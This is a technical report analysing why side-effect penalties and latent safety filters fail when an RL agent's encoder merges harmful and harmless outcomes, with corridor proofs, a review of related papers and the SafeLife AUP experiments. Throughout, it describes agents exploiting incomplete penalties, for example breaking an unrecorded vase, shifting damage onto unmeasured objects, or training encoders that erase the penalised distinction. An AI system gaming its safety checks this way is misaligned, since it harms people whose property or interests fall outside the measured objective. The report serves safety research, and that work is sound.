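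$Q^*$ assumes that the agent acts optimally after its first action. If the agent goes back from square 3 to square 2, its best plan is to cross again at once, so the blocked square makes no difference. Bisimulation compares the next states themselves. A careful step back from square 3 leads to (2, intact) or (2, broken). The shards make these two states different, so bisimulation must also distinguish the intact and broken states in square 3. In square 4, every type of representation may merge the intact and broken states, even with shards, because the episode is over and no reward can follow.

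In a deterministic environment, bisimulation keeps a change in the world if that change would alter the task rewards from some sequence of actions, even a foolish one. It therefore keeps the breaking of a vase if the shards block a path, but not if the damage matters only to the vase's owner.

The test depends on reward because merged states must have the same reward. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the same requirement for an output it calls the observation, which need not be the reward. If the designer added the vase's condition to the observation, a bisimulation would have to keep it.

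### Merging as the correct solution

These definitions apply directly to neural networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that one can treat a network's latent features as a state abstraction and its remaining layers as a value function computed on that abstraction. Training then amounts to a search for a good abstraction, and the loss determines what counts as good.

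DeepMDP, a method from 2019, trains an encoder towards bisimulation. As Luo and colleagues describe it, DeepMDP adds two terms to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. For an observation $x$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next observation $x'$, they are

$$\big(\hat{R}(\phi(x), a) - r\big)^2 \quad \text{and} \quad -\log \hat{P}\big(\phi(x') \mid \phi(x), a\big)$$

The first term requires the latent state to predict the reward, and the second requires it to predict the next latent state. They correspond to the two halves of the bisimulation condition.

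In the vase corridor, an encoder that keeps only the square satisfies both halves, so it can bring both terms to exactly zero. No encoder can score better, so this one has solved the training problem correctly, and more data, longer training or a larger network would give the designer no reason to expect the encoder to start representing the vase.

DeepMDP's two terms allow the encoder to drop the vase but don't push it to. An encoder that keeps both the square and the vase can also reach zero. Other methods do push, because they train the distances between codes to match a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave:

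$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big( |r(s_1, a) - r(s_2, a)| + \gamma \, W\big(p(\cdot \mid s_1, a),\, p(\cdot \mid s_2, a)\big) \Big)$$

$W$ is the average distance, under $d$ itself, between the states that follow $s_1$ and those that follow $s_2$, when they are paired to minimize that average. Bisimilar states are at distance 0. Deep bisimulation for control (DBC), a 2020 method, penalizes the encoder whenever the distance between two codes differs from a target of this kind. The ideal target for an intact and a broken vase in the same square is 0, so DBC penalizes an encoder that gives them different codes.

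DBC's target is coarser than full bisimulation. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC compares only what happens under the agent's current policy. Suppose that policy always crosses carelessly and walks on to square 4. It never steps back, so the target distance between the states with an intact and a broken vase is 0, even when shards block square 1. In the version that Luo and colleagues tested, DBC also includes DeepMDP's two loss terms, which require the encoder to record the shards if the training data contain attempts to step back. Those terms would then conflict with the target distance of 0.

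This research aims to discard what the task doesn't need. Luo and colleagues study worlds whose states split into a part that determines the reward and a part they call noise, such as a video playing behind a simulated robot. They define perfect denoising as merging all observations that differ only in the noise, and prove that the bisimulation metric gives such observations a distance of 0. Their definition requires noise to change independently of the agent's actions, so it excludes the vase, which the agent breaks. The bisimulation metric still ignores whether the vase is broken, because it discards any difference that doesn't affect reward, even one the agent caused.

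Methods that pick features from a human-readable list have the same aim. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026), the agent acts on a few yes-or-no concepts drawn from a larger bank. The algorithm chooses concepts to separate states with different Q-values or best actions. If $\epsilon$ is the largest Q-value difference between any two merged states, the agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, which is loose, but merging states that differ only in whether the vase is intact gives $\epsilon = 0$, so the agent loses no value. Even if the bank included the concept "the vase is intact", the selection criterion would not favor it.

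*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for a text description of the state that is sufficient for one fixed language-model agent, and measures sufficiency by that agent's performance. Under this criterion, a sentence reporting a broken vase can be left out if omitting it doesn't affect the agent's performance.

### Value equivalence and MuZero

Bisimulation requires a latent state from which one can predict every reward. Some world models have an easier target. Grimm and colleagues, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), argued that a model used for planning needs to be right only about values. They call a model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$, every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$ and every state,

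$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}\big[r + \gamma v(s')\big]$$

where $\pi$ chooses the action. The larger the two sets, the fewer models qualify. If they include every policy and every function, only the true model is left.

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about the vase even if it merges no states. For example, a model of the corridor could keep all eight states but predict that no crossing breaks the vase. Its values would still be exactly right for policies and functions that depend only on the square. An agent that used this model to forecast its side effects would not predict that it breaks the vase.

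The same group's *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relaxes the target further by dropping the set of functions and requiring only that each policy in $\Pi$ have the same value in the model as in the environment. More than one model can satisfy this even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and any of them is good enough to find an optimal policy for the task. The paper also shows that the loss used by the planning system MuZero can be understood as an upper bound on the error in this kind of equivalence.

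MuZero's training works as follows. The encoder turns recent observations into a latent state. The model then steps forward through the next few actions that the agent actually took, producing a new latent state for each. At every step it predicts three things, and the loss compares each prediction with a target:

- the reward, with the reward the agent received;
- the value, with an estimate built from later rewards;
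- the policy, with the action probabilities that MuZero's search produced.

In the original system, no term in the loss compares the predicted latent state with an encoding of the next camera image. In the corridor, all three targets depend only on the square. With shards, the value after a step back does differ between the two cases, but the loss reflects this only if the agent sometimes steps back during training, which a well-trained agent would seldom do.

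### Objectives that don't use reward

A designer could try to avoid this problem by training the encoder without any reward, but whether that protects the vase depends on the training objective used instead.

Reconstruction trains the encoder so that a second network, the decoder, can redraw the observation from the latent state. This training does not depend on the task, so the vase counts as much as anything else of the same size in the picture. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) lists this as a drawback because the encoder also captures background details that are often irrelevant for control. For side effects, the concern is that the encoder may leave out things that matter. A loss that adds up errors over pixels weights each object by its area and contrast. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a vase 3 pixels wide and 3 high covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels,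 or about 0.2 percent. If the latent state is too small to hold everything, leaving out a small vase is among the omissions that increase the loss least, however much its owner values it.

A model can be trained to predict the next latent state instead of pixels. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an encoder produces a code for each video frame, and a predictor uses the current code and the action to predict the next code. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted code and the code of the actual next frame. This loss alone has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder gives every frame the same code and the predictor is always right. *LeWorldModel* prevents collapse by adding a second term that pushes the codes to spread out like a multidimensional bell curve.

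The spreading term rules out an encoder that keeps nothing, but it doesn't determine which features the encoder keeps. In the corridor, a code that contains only the square is perfectly predictable, and so is one that also contains the vase. Maes and colleagues report recovering physical quantities from the trained codes, which suggests that this objective retains a good deal about the scene in practice. But the loss doesn't guarantee that the code includes the condition of a particular object.

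Inverse dynamics is the most interesting case for side effects. Ivashkov and colleagues combine next-state prediction with a network that predicts the agent's action from the latent states before and after it. A collapsed encoder would give this network the same input every time, so its best prediction would be a constant. To do better, the network needs latent states that retain evidence of what the agent did.

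In the original corridor, that evidence includes the vase. An agent that crosses from (2, intact) ends up in square 3 whether it was careless or careful, and only the vase's condition shows which. If the encoder omits the vase's condition, the inverse network can't tell the two crossings apart, so training favors keeping it. The training objective uses no reward and doesn't mention vases, but the representation retains the side effect because the agent caused it.

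But this protection disappears if the only way to cross always breaks the vase. The change of square then reveals the action on its own, and the encoder can drop the vase without losing information about the action. The same is often true when a robot arm knocks something over, because the arm's movement already shows which command it received. The encoder can also drop delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks three steps later, the breakage adds no information about the action taken just before it, and Ivashkov and colleagues' network compares only adjacent steps.

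### What a trained network actually keeps

A trained encoder may keep information that its loss function allows it to discard. DeepMDP's loss is the same whether an encoder keeps information about the vase or drops it, so the outcome depends on the network's starting weights, the length of the code and the course of training. Codes often have far more room than the task needs, and image features that help locate the agent may also carry information about nearby objects. A designer therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a particular encoder has kept the vase.

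Ivashkov and colleagues give an example of an encoder that discarded what the agent could not control. They trained it on images of a single dot that moved as the action directed. Its code had 64 numbers, but almost all of the variation lay along two directions, matching the dot's two coordinates. When they added a second dot that moved at random, the number of directions in use still matched what the agent could control, so the code had effectively dropped the second dot.

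This result doesn't carry over directly to the vase. Encoding a randomly moving dot makes the next latent state harder to predict, which raises the prediction loss. A vase that stays intact until somebody breaks it is easy to predict, so encoding it doesn't raise the loss in this way.

Even a loss designed to produce merging may have little effect on how much merging occurs. Luo and colleagues compared five methods, which train codes to match behavioral distances, with simpler baselines, including DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of simulated control task and distraction. They scored each encoder on how well it filtered out the distractions and on the reward its agent earned. When they isolated the distance loss by training an encoder on it alone, filtering improved only marginally.

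## Why a penalty cannot tell merged outcomes apart

A penalty computed on the corridor's four latent states cannot protect the vase, whatever deviation measure it uses. The proof and the corridor calculations that follow are original to this report, but the formulas come from the papers already discussed.

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and can take action $a$, which leads to $s_a$, or action $b$, which leads to $s_b$. The encoder merges the two results, so $\phi(s_a) = \phi(s_b)$. Let $s'$ be the baseline state. Under all three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction), $s'$ is the same whichever action the agent takes now. If the penalty uses only latent states, then

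$$d(\phi(s_a); \phi(s')) = d(\phi(s_b); \phi(s'))$$

because $d$ receives the same two inputs on both sides. The penalty therefore cancels when the agent compares the two actions:

$$\big[r(s,a) - \beta d(\phi(s_a); \phi(s'))\big] - \big[r(s,b) - \beta d(\phi(s_b); \phi(s'))\big] = r(s,a) - r(s,b)$$

On that step, the task reward alone determines the ranking of the two actions for every value of $\beta$. The proof holds for any $d$, including a distance, a difference in values or a large neural network.

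In the original corridor, the codes never diverge on a later step either, because the next square depends only on the current square and the action. Replacing a careful crossing with a careless one in any plan therefore leaves every later latent state, penalty and reward the same, and saves the agent 0.1. So the best plan never includes a careful crossing.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a closely related result in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A latent safety filter checks a robot's latent state and replaces a proposed action when it predicts a failure. If two true states share a latent state, the filter either allows an action in both or replaces it in both. When that action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the filter is wrong in at least one.

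Klassen, McIlraith and Muise had raised the same concern in 2022 about symbolic planning, where a program searches for a plan in a model made of discrete facts. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, they point out that a learned model may lack the vocabulary to describe some side effect, so a person who foresees it cannot directly make avoiding it part of the goal. They argue that safety methods "will be inadequate on learned representations" unless models learn more of an action's effects than one objective requires.

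### Relative reachability and AUP on four squares

Relative reachability computed on latent states averages over four squares instead of eight true states. The agent can reach all four squares from either square 2 or square 3, so the undiscounted penalty is 0 for both crossings. The same penalty computed on the true states is 0.5 for the careless crossing.

With a reachability discount of 0.99, both crossings get a penalty of 0.005, the same as the careful crossing gets when the penalty is computed on the true states. If the penalty applies to every move, the total for the walk from square 1 to square 4 is about $0.0147\beta$, discounted to the start, and the discounted reward is 0.98. An agent with $\beta$ below about 67 therefore walks to square 4 and breaks the vase, while one with $\beta$ above that never leaves square 1. No value of $\beta$ produces a careful crossing.

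AUP also misses the breakage. An auxiliary reward on latent states assigns a number to each square. Suppose again that the value of a state is the highest reward the agent can reach and keep. That value is the highest of the same four numbers before and after either crossing, so both crossings get a penalty of 0. On the true states, each extra random reward halved the probability that the penalty would miss the breakage, but on the four squares thirty rewards are no better than one because every reward misses it.

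AUP's Q-values also take the action as an input, but this doesn't separate the two crossings if the auxiliary reward depends only on the square, because the action then affects the Q-value only through the square it leads to. Turner and colleagues also allow auxiliary rewards that depend on the action, although in their experiments they drew the rewards over states. A random reward for each pair of square and action would give the two crossings different penalties, but the careful crossing would be just as likely to get the larger one, and the penalties would stay the same after the vase was broken.

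### Where the encoder enters the calculation

The proof covers penalties that use latent states throughout. A designer might use the encoder in only some parts of the calculation:

- the states being compared, if the designer encodes the actual state and the baseline before measuring their difference;
- the auxiliary rewards, or for relative reachability the list of states that the agent should still be able to reach;
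- the input of the value functions;
- the model that produces the baseline.

If a penalty compares latent states, or uses value functions that take only latent states as input, it is the same for merged outcomes however detailed the auxiliary rewards are. A designer could write a reward for an intact vase and compute it from a simulator's true state during training, and the penalty would still not protect the vase. If the network that estimates future reward receives only the square, its estimate for square 3 averages over training visits with an intact vase and visits with a broken one.

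If only the auxiliary rewards use latent states, and the agent learns their values from full observations, the penalty may still detect a harm that the representation merges with a harmless outcome. Whether it does depends on how the harm affects the agent's later movements.

In the original corridor it does nothing, so even exact values don't help. To see this, write an auxiliary reward as $\rho(\phi(s))$ and compute its optimal value by repeated updates that start from $V_0 = 0$:

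$$V_{k+1}(s) = \rho(\phi(s)) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_k(s')$$

Suppose $V_k$ is equal on merged states. The first term of $V_{k+1}$ is equal on them by definition. The sum then depends only on the probability of landing in each fiber, which a bisimulation requires to be the same for merged states. So $V_{k+1}$ is also equal on merged states, and so is the limit. The correct value is therefore the same whether or not the vase is broken, even if the value network receives a clear image of the broken vase.

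Now suppose that shards from the broken vase block the way into square 1. The agent can still reach all four squares after a careful crossing, but only squares 2, 3 and 4 after a careless one. With the four squares as targets, undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4 for the careless crossing and 0 for the careful one, so the careful crossing scores higher for any $\beta$ above 0.4.

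| Parts that use only the square | Careless and careful crossing, no shards | Careless and careful crossing, with shards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 and 0 | 0.57 and 0 |
| Target states only | 0 and 0 | 0.25 and 0 |
| Input of the value functions only | Equal | Equal |
| Target states and value functions | 0 and 0 | Equal |

(The top right entry is 4/7, because the shards rule out one of the eight true states.)

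When the values depend only on the square, the size of the penalty depends on how often the vase was intact in the training data. Suppose the network estimates the reachability of square 1 as 0.9 from square 2 and 0.5 from square 3, and gets every other reachability right. The penalty is then $(0.9 - 0.5)/4 = 0.1$ for either kind of crossing.

Random auxiliary rewards over the four squares, with exact values, detect the shards less reliably. A reward detects the breakage only if its highest number is on square 1, which happens with probability 1/4. Five such rewards all miss it with probability $(3/4)^5$, about 24 percent, compared with 3 percent for five rewards over the eight original states. The average penalty is $4/5 - 3/4 = 0.05$, so $\beta$ typically has to be above 2.

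The penalty is for losing access to square 1, so it protects the vase only because the shards would block the way. If the agent could sweep up the shards afterwards, square 1 would stay reachable and the penalty would fall back to 0, even though the vase was still broken. The agent that Turner and colleagues trained in the grid-based game SafeLife was a mixed case of this kind: its auxiliary reward came from an encoder, while its Q-network took the game screen as input.

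Errors in the baseline model have a different effect. Vereecken and colleagues show that when merged states lead to different latent states, a single encoder is compatible with many latent models, one for each way of weighting the true states it merges. A latent model trained on data weights each true state by how often it occurred in that data.

Suppose an encoder records whether a vase is intact but not whether the conveyor belt beneath it is running. If the belt is running, the vase will break on the next step unless the agent takes it off. If the belt ran in half of the training data, the model predicts a 1/2 chance of breakage whenever the agent does nothing. Let the penalty be the absolute difference between this prediction and what actually happens, counting 1 for a broken vase and 0 for an intact one. The penalty is then always 1/2, whether the agent smashes the vase, leaves a stationary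 vase alone, or rescues a moving one, so it has no influence on what the agent does.

### Damage that becomes visible later

Merged states can become distinguishable later. In the corridor with shards, the previous section's encoder, which keeps only optimal values, may merge the states with the vase intact and broken in squares 3 and 4, but it has to separate them in square 2. That leaves five latent states: square 1, square 2 with the vase intact, square 2 with shards, square 3 and square 4.

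Suppose the vase was intact in half of the training visits to square 3. A value function then estimates a 1/2 chance of getting from there to square 1, and the same chance of getting to square 2 with the vase intact. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore gives a penalty of $(1/2 + 1/2)/5 = 1/5$ for either crossing. If an agent that broke the vase steps back to square 2, its code changes to the one for square 2 with shards. Both chances drop to 0, and the agent incurs another penalty of 1/5.

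The extra penalty therefore falls on the step that reveals the damage instead of the step that caused it. An agent avoids this penalty by walking straight on to square 4, so it has a reason not to go back.

Inaction rollouts help only if the damage becomes visible in the representation while the agent does nothing, and only if the rollout comes before the encoding. When a simulator runs the two true states forward and the designer encodes the results, the codes can differ. A latent model instead runs the code forward, and because both outcomes have the same code, it makes the same prediction for both.

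A memory of earlier codes can sometimes recover what the current code lacks. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, analyze a system with a visible variable $v$, which the encoder keeps, and a hidden variable $w$, which it drops. The visible variable changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = u + cw$$

where $u$ is the control input, and the hidden variable changes at the rate $bv - aw$. If $c$ is not zero, the hidden variable pushes on the visible one, and a monitor can work it out by subtracting $u$ from the visible rate of change and dividing by $c$. The smaller $c$ is, the more this division amplifies any measurement error. If $c$ is zero, $w$ leaves no trace in $v$, and if $a$ is also negative, $w$ can grow without limit.

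In that last case, the system has two trajectories with the same codes and inputs at every moment, but one is permanently safe and the other becomes increasingly unsafe. No function of the past codes and inputs can tell them apart, even though the latent model predicts every code exactly. The same paper gives a more physical example, a cart that balances a pole. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and speed but drops the cart's position. Two runs produce the same latent history, but in one the cart leaves its track after 1.8 seconds, and in the other it leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

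The corridor differs in that the agent's record of its actions shows whether it crossed carelessly. A penalty with access to that record could be higher for careless crossings, but a learning algorithm would find no evidence in the later codes or rewards that those crossings do any damage.

### Nearly merged states

Much the same happens when the two codes are very close together instead of identical. Suppose the penalty varies smoothly with the latent state, meaning that its value changes by at most $K$ per unit of latent distance. If the codes after the careless and the careful crossing are a distance $\epsilon$ apart, the difference $D$ between the two charges satisfies

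$$D \le K\epsilon$$

The agent crosses carefully only if $\beta D > 0.1$, so $\beta$ has to be above $0.1/(K\epsilon)$. But a larger $\beta$ also increases the penalties for ordinary movement. With discounted relative reachability, a careful agent no longer sets out once $\beta$ exceeds about 60. So if $D$ is below roughly 0.0017, no value of $\beta$ makes the agent cross carefully, just as with exact merging.

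Mootz and colleagues measured how close such codes can be. They trained a world model, without safety labels, on a simulated ball rolling through a maze with one movable block. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, chosen so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The camera images showed the block, but the model's latent states for the two scenes in a pair were nearly identical. The median distance between them was about 1/100,000 of the median distance between dangerous scenes from different pairs.

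A classifier trained on these codes to predict danger scored the two scenes in each pair within 0.00016 of each other. The resulting filter refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

A penalty doesn't have to be smooth, so a designer who knew which latent direction encoded the block's position could stretch it until the difference was large. But finding that direction requires examples of the harm, and a penalty that amplifies a very faint signal also amplifies noise of the same size.

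### Charges for changes that matter to nobody

Encoders can also keep details that are irrelevant to side effects, and the penalty then applies to changes in those details too. For comparison, Turner and colleagues penalized every changed cell in SafeLife, which constrained the agent even when it moved crates it could have put back. Klassen and colleagues describe a planning method that changes as few recorded facts as possible, without identifying which changes are harmful.

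Excess penalties usually make an agent timid, but combined with merging they can make it more destructive. Suppose the agent has a battery with one unit of charge, which it uses up if it crosses carefully. The agent can't recharge the battery itself, but anyone else could do so overnight. Once the battery is empty, the careful action no longer moves the agent. Because the battery affects the agent's movements and therefore its reward, a reward-trained encoder represents the battery but, as before, not the vase.

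There are now eight latent states, one for each combination of square and battery level. After a careless crossing, the agent still has its unit of charge and can reach all eight. After a careful crossing, it can reach only the four with an empty battery. Relative reachability assigns a penalty of 0 to the careless crossing and 0.5 to the careful one, the reverse of the penalties on the corridor's true states. The penalty now gives the agent an incentive to break the vase, and raising $\beta$ strengthens that incentive.

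### Optimization pressure

A weak agent may never discover that it can save 0.1 by being careless, but a strong optimizer searches for such savings. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens when an objective omits some of the things a person values.

In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes. The person's utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute. A resource limit makes some combinations of attributes impossible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's objective strictly increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot changes the world gradually through possible states and raises its objective as far as possible.

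If this process settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could take a little more from an ignored attribute and spend the freed resources on one that counts. This need not be a disaster if the lowest values are tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any chosen level:

- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
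- At least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

Given the second condition, the first is necessary and sufficient for the result to hold for every objective of this kind, whatever algorithm the robot uses. It holds, for example, when each attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses and some technical conditions are met.

Their example is a recommendation system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below 0, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1 (an original calculation from their formulas). The floor at 0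 limits the damage, which is why the theorem requires an attribute that can fall a long way.

The theorem fits open-ended tasks in worlds where there is always more to take. It doesn't apply directly to the vase corridor. The corridor has only one vase, so the loss is limited, and the task ends after a reward of 1, so the agent has nothing more to gain. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), reviewers raised concerns about how far the results apply to real settings and how transparent the conditions are.

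The paper's argument for limiting impact is more useful for latent penalties. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds constant every attribute its objective ignores, and the objective matches the person's utility for the other attributes, then any gain in the objective is a real gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to hold the ignored attributes constant when they are numerous and unknown. A reward-trained encoder makes this even harder, because it tends to keep the attributes that the objective includes and drop the others.

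A penalty that covers only some objects can also shift harm onto the ones it misses. For example, an agent might have two routes and have to break a vase on either one. The encoder records the cheap vase on the left but not the valuable one on the right. The left route is better for the task by 0.05, so without a penalty the agent breaks the cheap vase. If the penalty is 0.5 for breaking that vase and 0 for breaking the other, any $\beta$ above 0.1 makes the agent go right. The measured impact falls to 0, but the actual damage rises because the agent now breaks the valuable vase.

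A milder optimizer has less scope to do this, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists *Consequences of Misaligned AI* among several works that discuss limits on optimization power. The theorem allows utility to rise at first and fall only later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, near the starting state, a robot that wastes no resources makes the person better off if its objective covers the attributes the person currently cares about most. An incomplete latent penalty might likewise be useful for a weak agent but fail for a stronger one with the same encoder.

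### When the encoder keeps training

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed encoder. In many agents, the encoder keeps learning alongside the policy, so the penalty for the same change in the world can vary during training.

Turner and colleagues learned their auxiliary Q-values while the penalty was active, and proved that the agent's penalized reward and its Q-values still converge. The auxiliary rewards in their gridworlds were fixed numbers attached to fixed states. If each auxiliary reward is instead a function of a code that keeps changing, the rewards change during learning and the proof no longer applies. In SafeLife, they trained the encoder and the auxiliary Q-network before penalized training and held both fixed during it. They left training the auxiliary and penalized agents simultaneously to future work.

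The rest of this analysis is an original derivation without experimental support. Suppose the encoder goes on learning to predict the total reward, with the penalty included. In the original corridor, two outcomes are then stable:

- If the encoder starts out keeping the vase, a careless crossing carries a charge when the vase is intact and none when it is already broken. The total reward differs between the two cases, so accurate prediction requires the encoder to go on keeping the vase.
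- If the encoder starts out without the vase, the charge is the same in both cases. The total reward doesn't depend on the vase, so training gives the encoder no reason to start keeping it.

The result can therefore depend on the order of training. An encoder trained on the task alone before the penalty begins may settle into the second outcome and stay there. The first outcome can also be unstable. Once the agent reliably crosses carefully, its recent experience contains no broken vases, and an encoder trained only on that experience can stop distinguishing broken vases from intact ones without performing any worse on it. The penalty for breaking a vase would then disappear, and crossing carelessly would again be the better choice.

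A more direct problem arises if the penalty's gradient reaches the encoder, as can happen in agents that improve their policy by differentiating through a world model's predicted rewards. Training can then lower the penalty either by changing what the agent does or by moving the codes for the intact and broken states closer together.

Let $g$ be the distance between those codes in a given square, and suppose the vase adds $g^2$ to the charge for a careless crossing. Suppose also that some other part of the training, such as reconstructing the image, pulls the distance towards $g_0$ with strength $\kappa$. While the agent is still crossing carelessly, the encoder minimizes

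$$\beta g^2 + \kappa (g - g_0)^2$$

The minimum is at $g = \kappa g_0/(\beta + \kappa)$. If nothing holds the codes apart, $\kappa$ is 0 and they merge completely. Otherwise the weighted charge is

$$\beta g^2 = \frac{\beta \kappa^2 g_0^2}{(\beta + \kappa)^2}$$

The penalty is largest at $\beta = \kappa$, where it equals $\kappa g_0^2/4$, and it falls as $\beta$ increases further. Protecting the vase requires a penalty of 0.1. With $\kappa = 1$ and $g_0 = 1$, a $\beta$ of 1 gives 0.25, which is enough, but a $\beta$ of 9 gives only 0.09. A designer who raised $\beta$ after the agent broke a vase could therefore weaken the protection. If $\kappa g_0^2$ is below 0.4, no value of $\beta$ is enough.

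The designer can block this gradient by treating the penalty as a fixed number when updating the encoder, as ordinary model-free methods do with reward. The designer's choices between training runs can still favor merging. Under undiscounted relative reachability, an agent whose code distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one crosses carefully and gets a penalized return of 0.88 from square 1. An agent whose encoder merges the two conditions breaks the vase, incurs no penalty and gets 0.98. A designer who trains many agents and keeps the one with the highest penalized return will therefore keep the one that breaks the vase.

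## The SafeLife experiments with a learned encoder

Only one published study has tested much of this in a trained agent. In 2020, Turner and colleagues moved attainable utility preservation (AUP) from gridworlds to SafeLife, a far larger game, and used a neural network to supply the auxiliary reward. The penalty reduced side effects on all four of their tasks, by between a quarter and nearly three quarters. However, they trained their encoder to reconstruct images, without using the task reward, so the result doesn't show how well a reward-trained encoder would work.

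### The game and its side-effect score

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) bases its benchmark on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. On each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three living neighbours. The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove cells next to it. In "append" tasks it earns points for filling blue squares with living cells, and in "prune" tasks for removing red cells. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

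Green patterns correspond to the vase. Disturbing them doesn't change the agent's score, and they are fragile. One extra cell beside a stable pattern can make the whole pattern collapse a few steps later.

Wainwright and Eckersley score the damage by comparing the board the agent leaves with one on which it never acted. They run both forward for 1,000 steps and record how often each square is green. They then find the changes that turn one arrangement into the other with the lowest total score. Moving a green cell by $n$ squares adds $\tanh(n/5)$, which is about 0.2 for one square and never more than 1. A cell that is missing altogether adds 1.

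*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example with seven green cells. The agent places a cell next to a stable structure, the structure collapses, and four of the green cells disappear. Dividing the cost by the original number of green cells gives a score of 4/7. In the 2020 AUP study, disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4 points to the score.

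Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. A penalty used in training must not single out green cells, because the benchmark is meant to show whether an agent avoids damage that nobody told it about.

### Penalizing every changed cell

Their own training penalty subtracts $\lambda$ points for every cell that differs from its starting state, except cells that contain the agent or its goals. They tested the trained agents ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task. The table gives part of their results, with each score as a fraction of the maximum possible for the level.

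| Task | $\lambda$ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Prune, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Append, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Prune, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
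| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |

On boards without spawners, the designer can trade task performance for safety. When spawners are present, the starting-state baseline causes the same kind of interference as in the Sushi gridworld. On the prune task, the agent destroys new yellow cells to return the board to its starting state, and yellow side effects rise from 0.09 to 0.91.

The penalty also failed on a third task, in which the agent only has to find the exit. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 reduced the share of levels the agent completed from 64 percent to 6.7 percent, without making it any safer.

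### Building an auxiliary reward from one number

The random auxiliary rewards of the gridworld study would not work in SafeLife, which has billions of states. An agent would need far too much experience to learn values for rewards with so little structure. Turner and colleagues therefore generated one auxiliary reward from the game screen, in four steps:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and saves the screens it sees.
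2. A variational autoencoder learns from these screens. Its encoder compresses each screen to a single number, and its decoder tries to redraw the screen from that number.
3. The encoder's output becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a Q-network learns how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action.
4. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The encoder and the Q-network stay fixed, while $\lambda$ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

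The main comparison is with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone for the same total number of steps. Two other agents have different penalties. One replaces the trained encoder with a random projection, which multiplies the pixels of a shrunken screen by fixed random weights and adds them up. The other is penalized for every changed cell, much as in SafeLife 1.0.

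For each task, Turner and colleagues generated four sets of eight levels, which they call curricula, and trained 18 agents per method across them. They tuned their settings only on the append-still-easy task and used them for every task.

### Results by task

| Task | AUP side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP reward compared with PPO | Random projection | Penalty on every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
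| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher | Less reward and more side effects than AUP | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About equal | Same as PPO | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn (with spawners) | 39% | 111% | 52% of PPO's side effects, same reward as AUP | Usually no reward at all |

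AUP did best in append-spawn, where the simple penalty on changed cells worked poorly. Yellow cells keep appearing there whatever the agent does, so the simple penalty applies constantly. AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and its agent earned more reward than PPO while disturbing less than half as many green cells. In the three tasks without spawners, the agent causes almost every change on the board, so a penalty on changed cells is close to the hidden score. That penalty either beat AUP on side effects or also did well.

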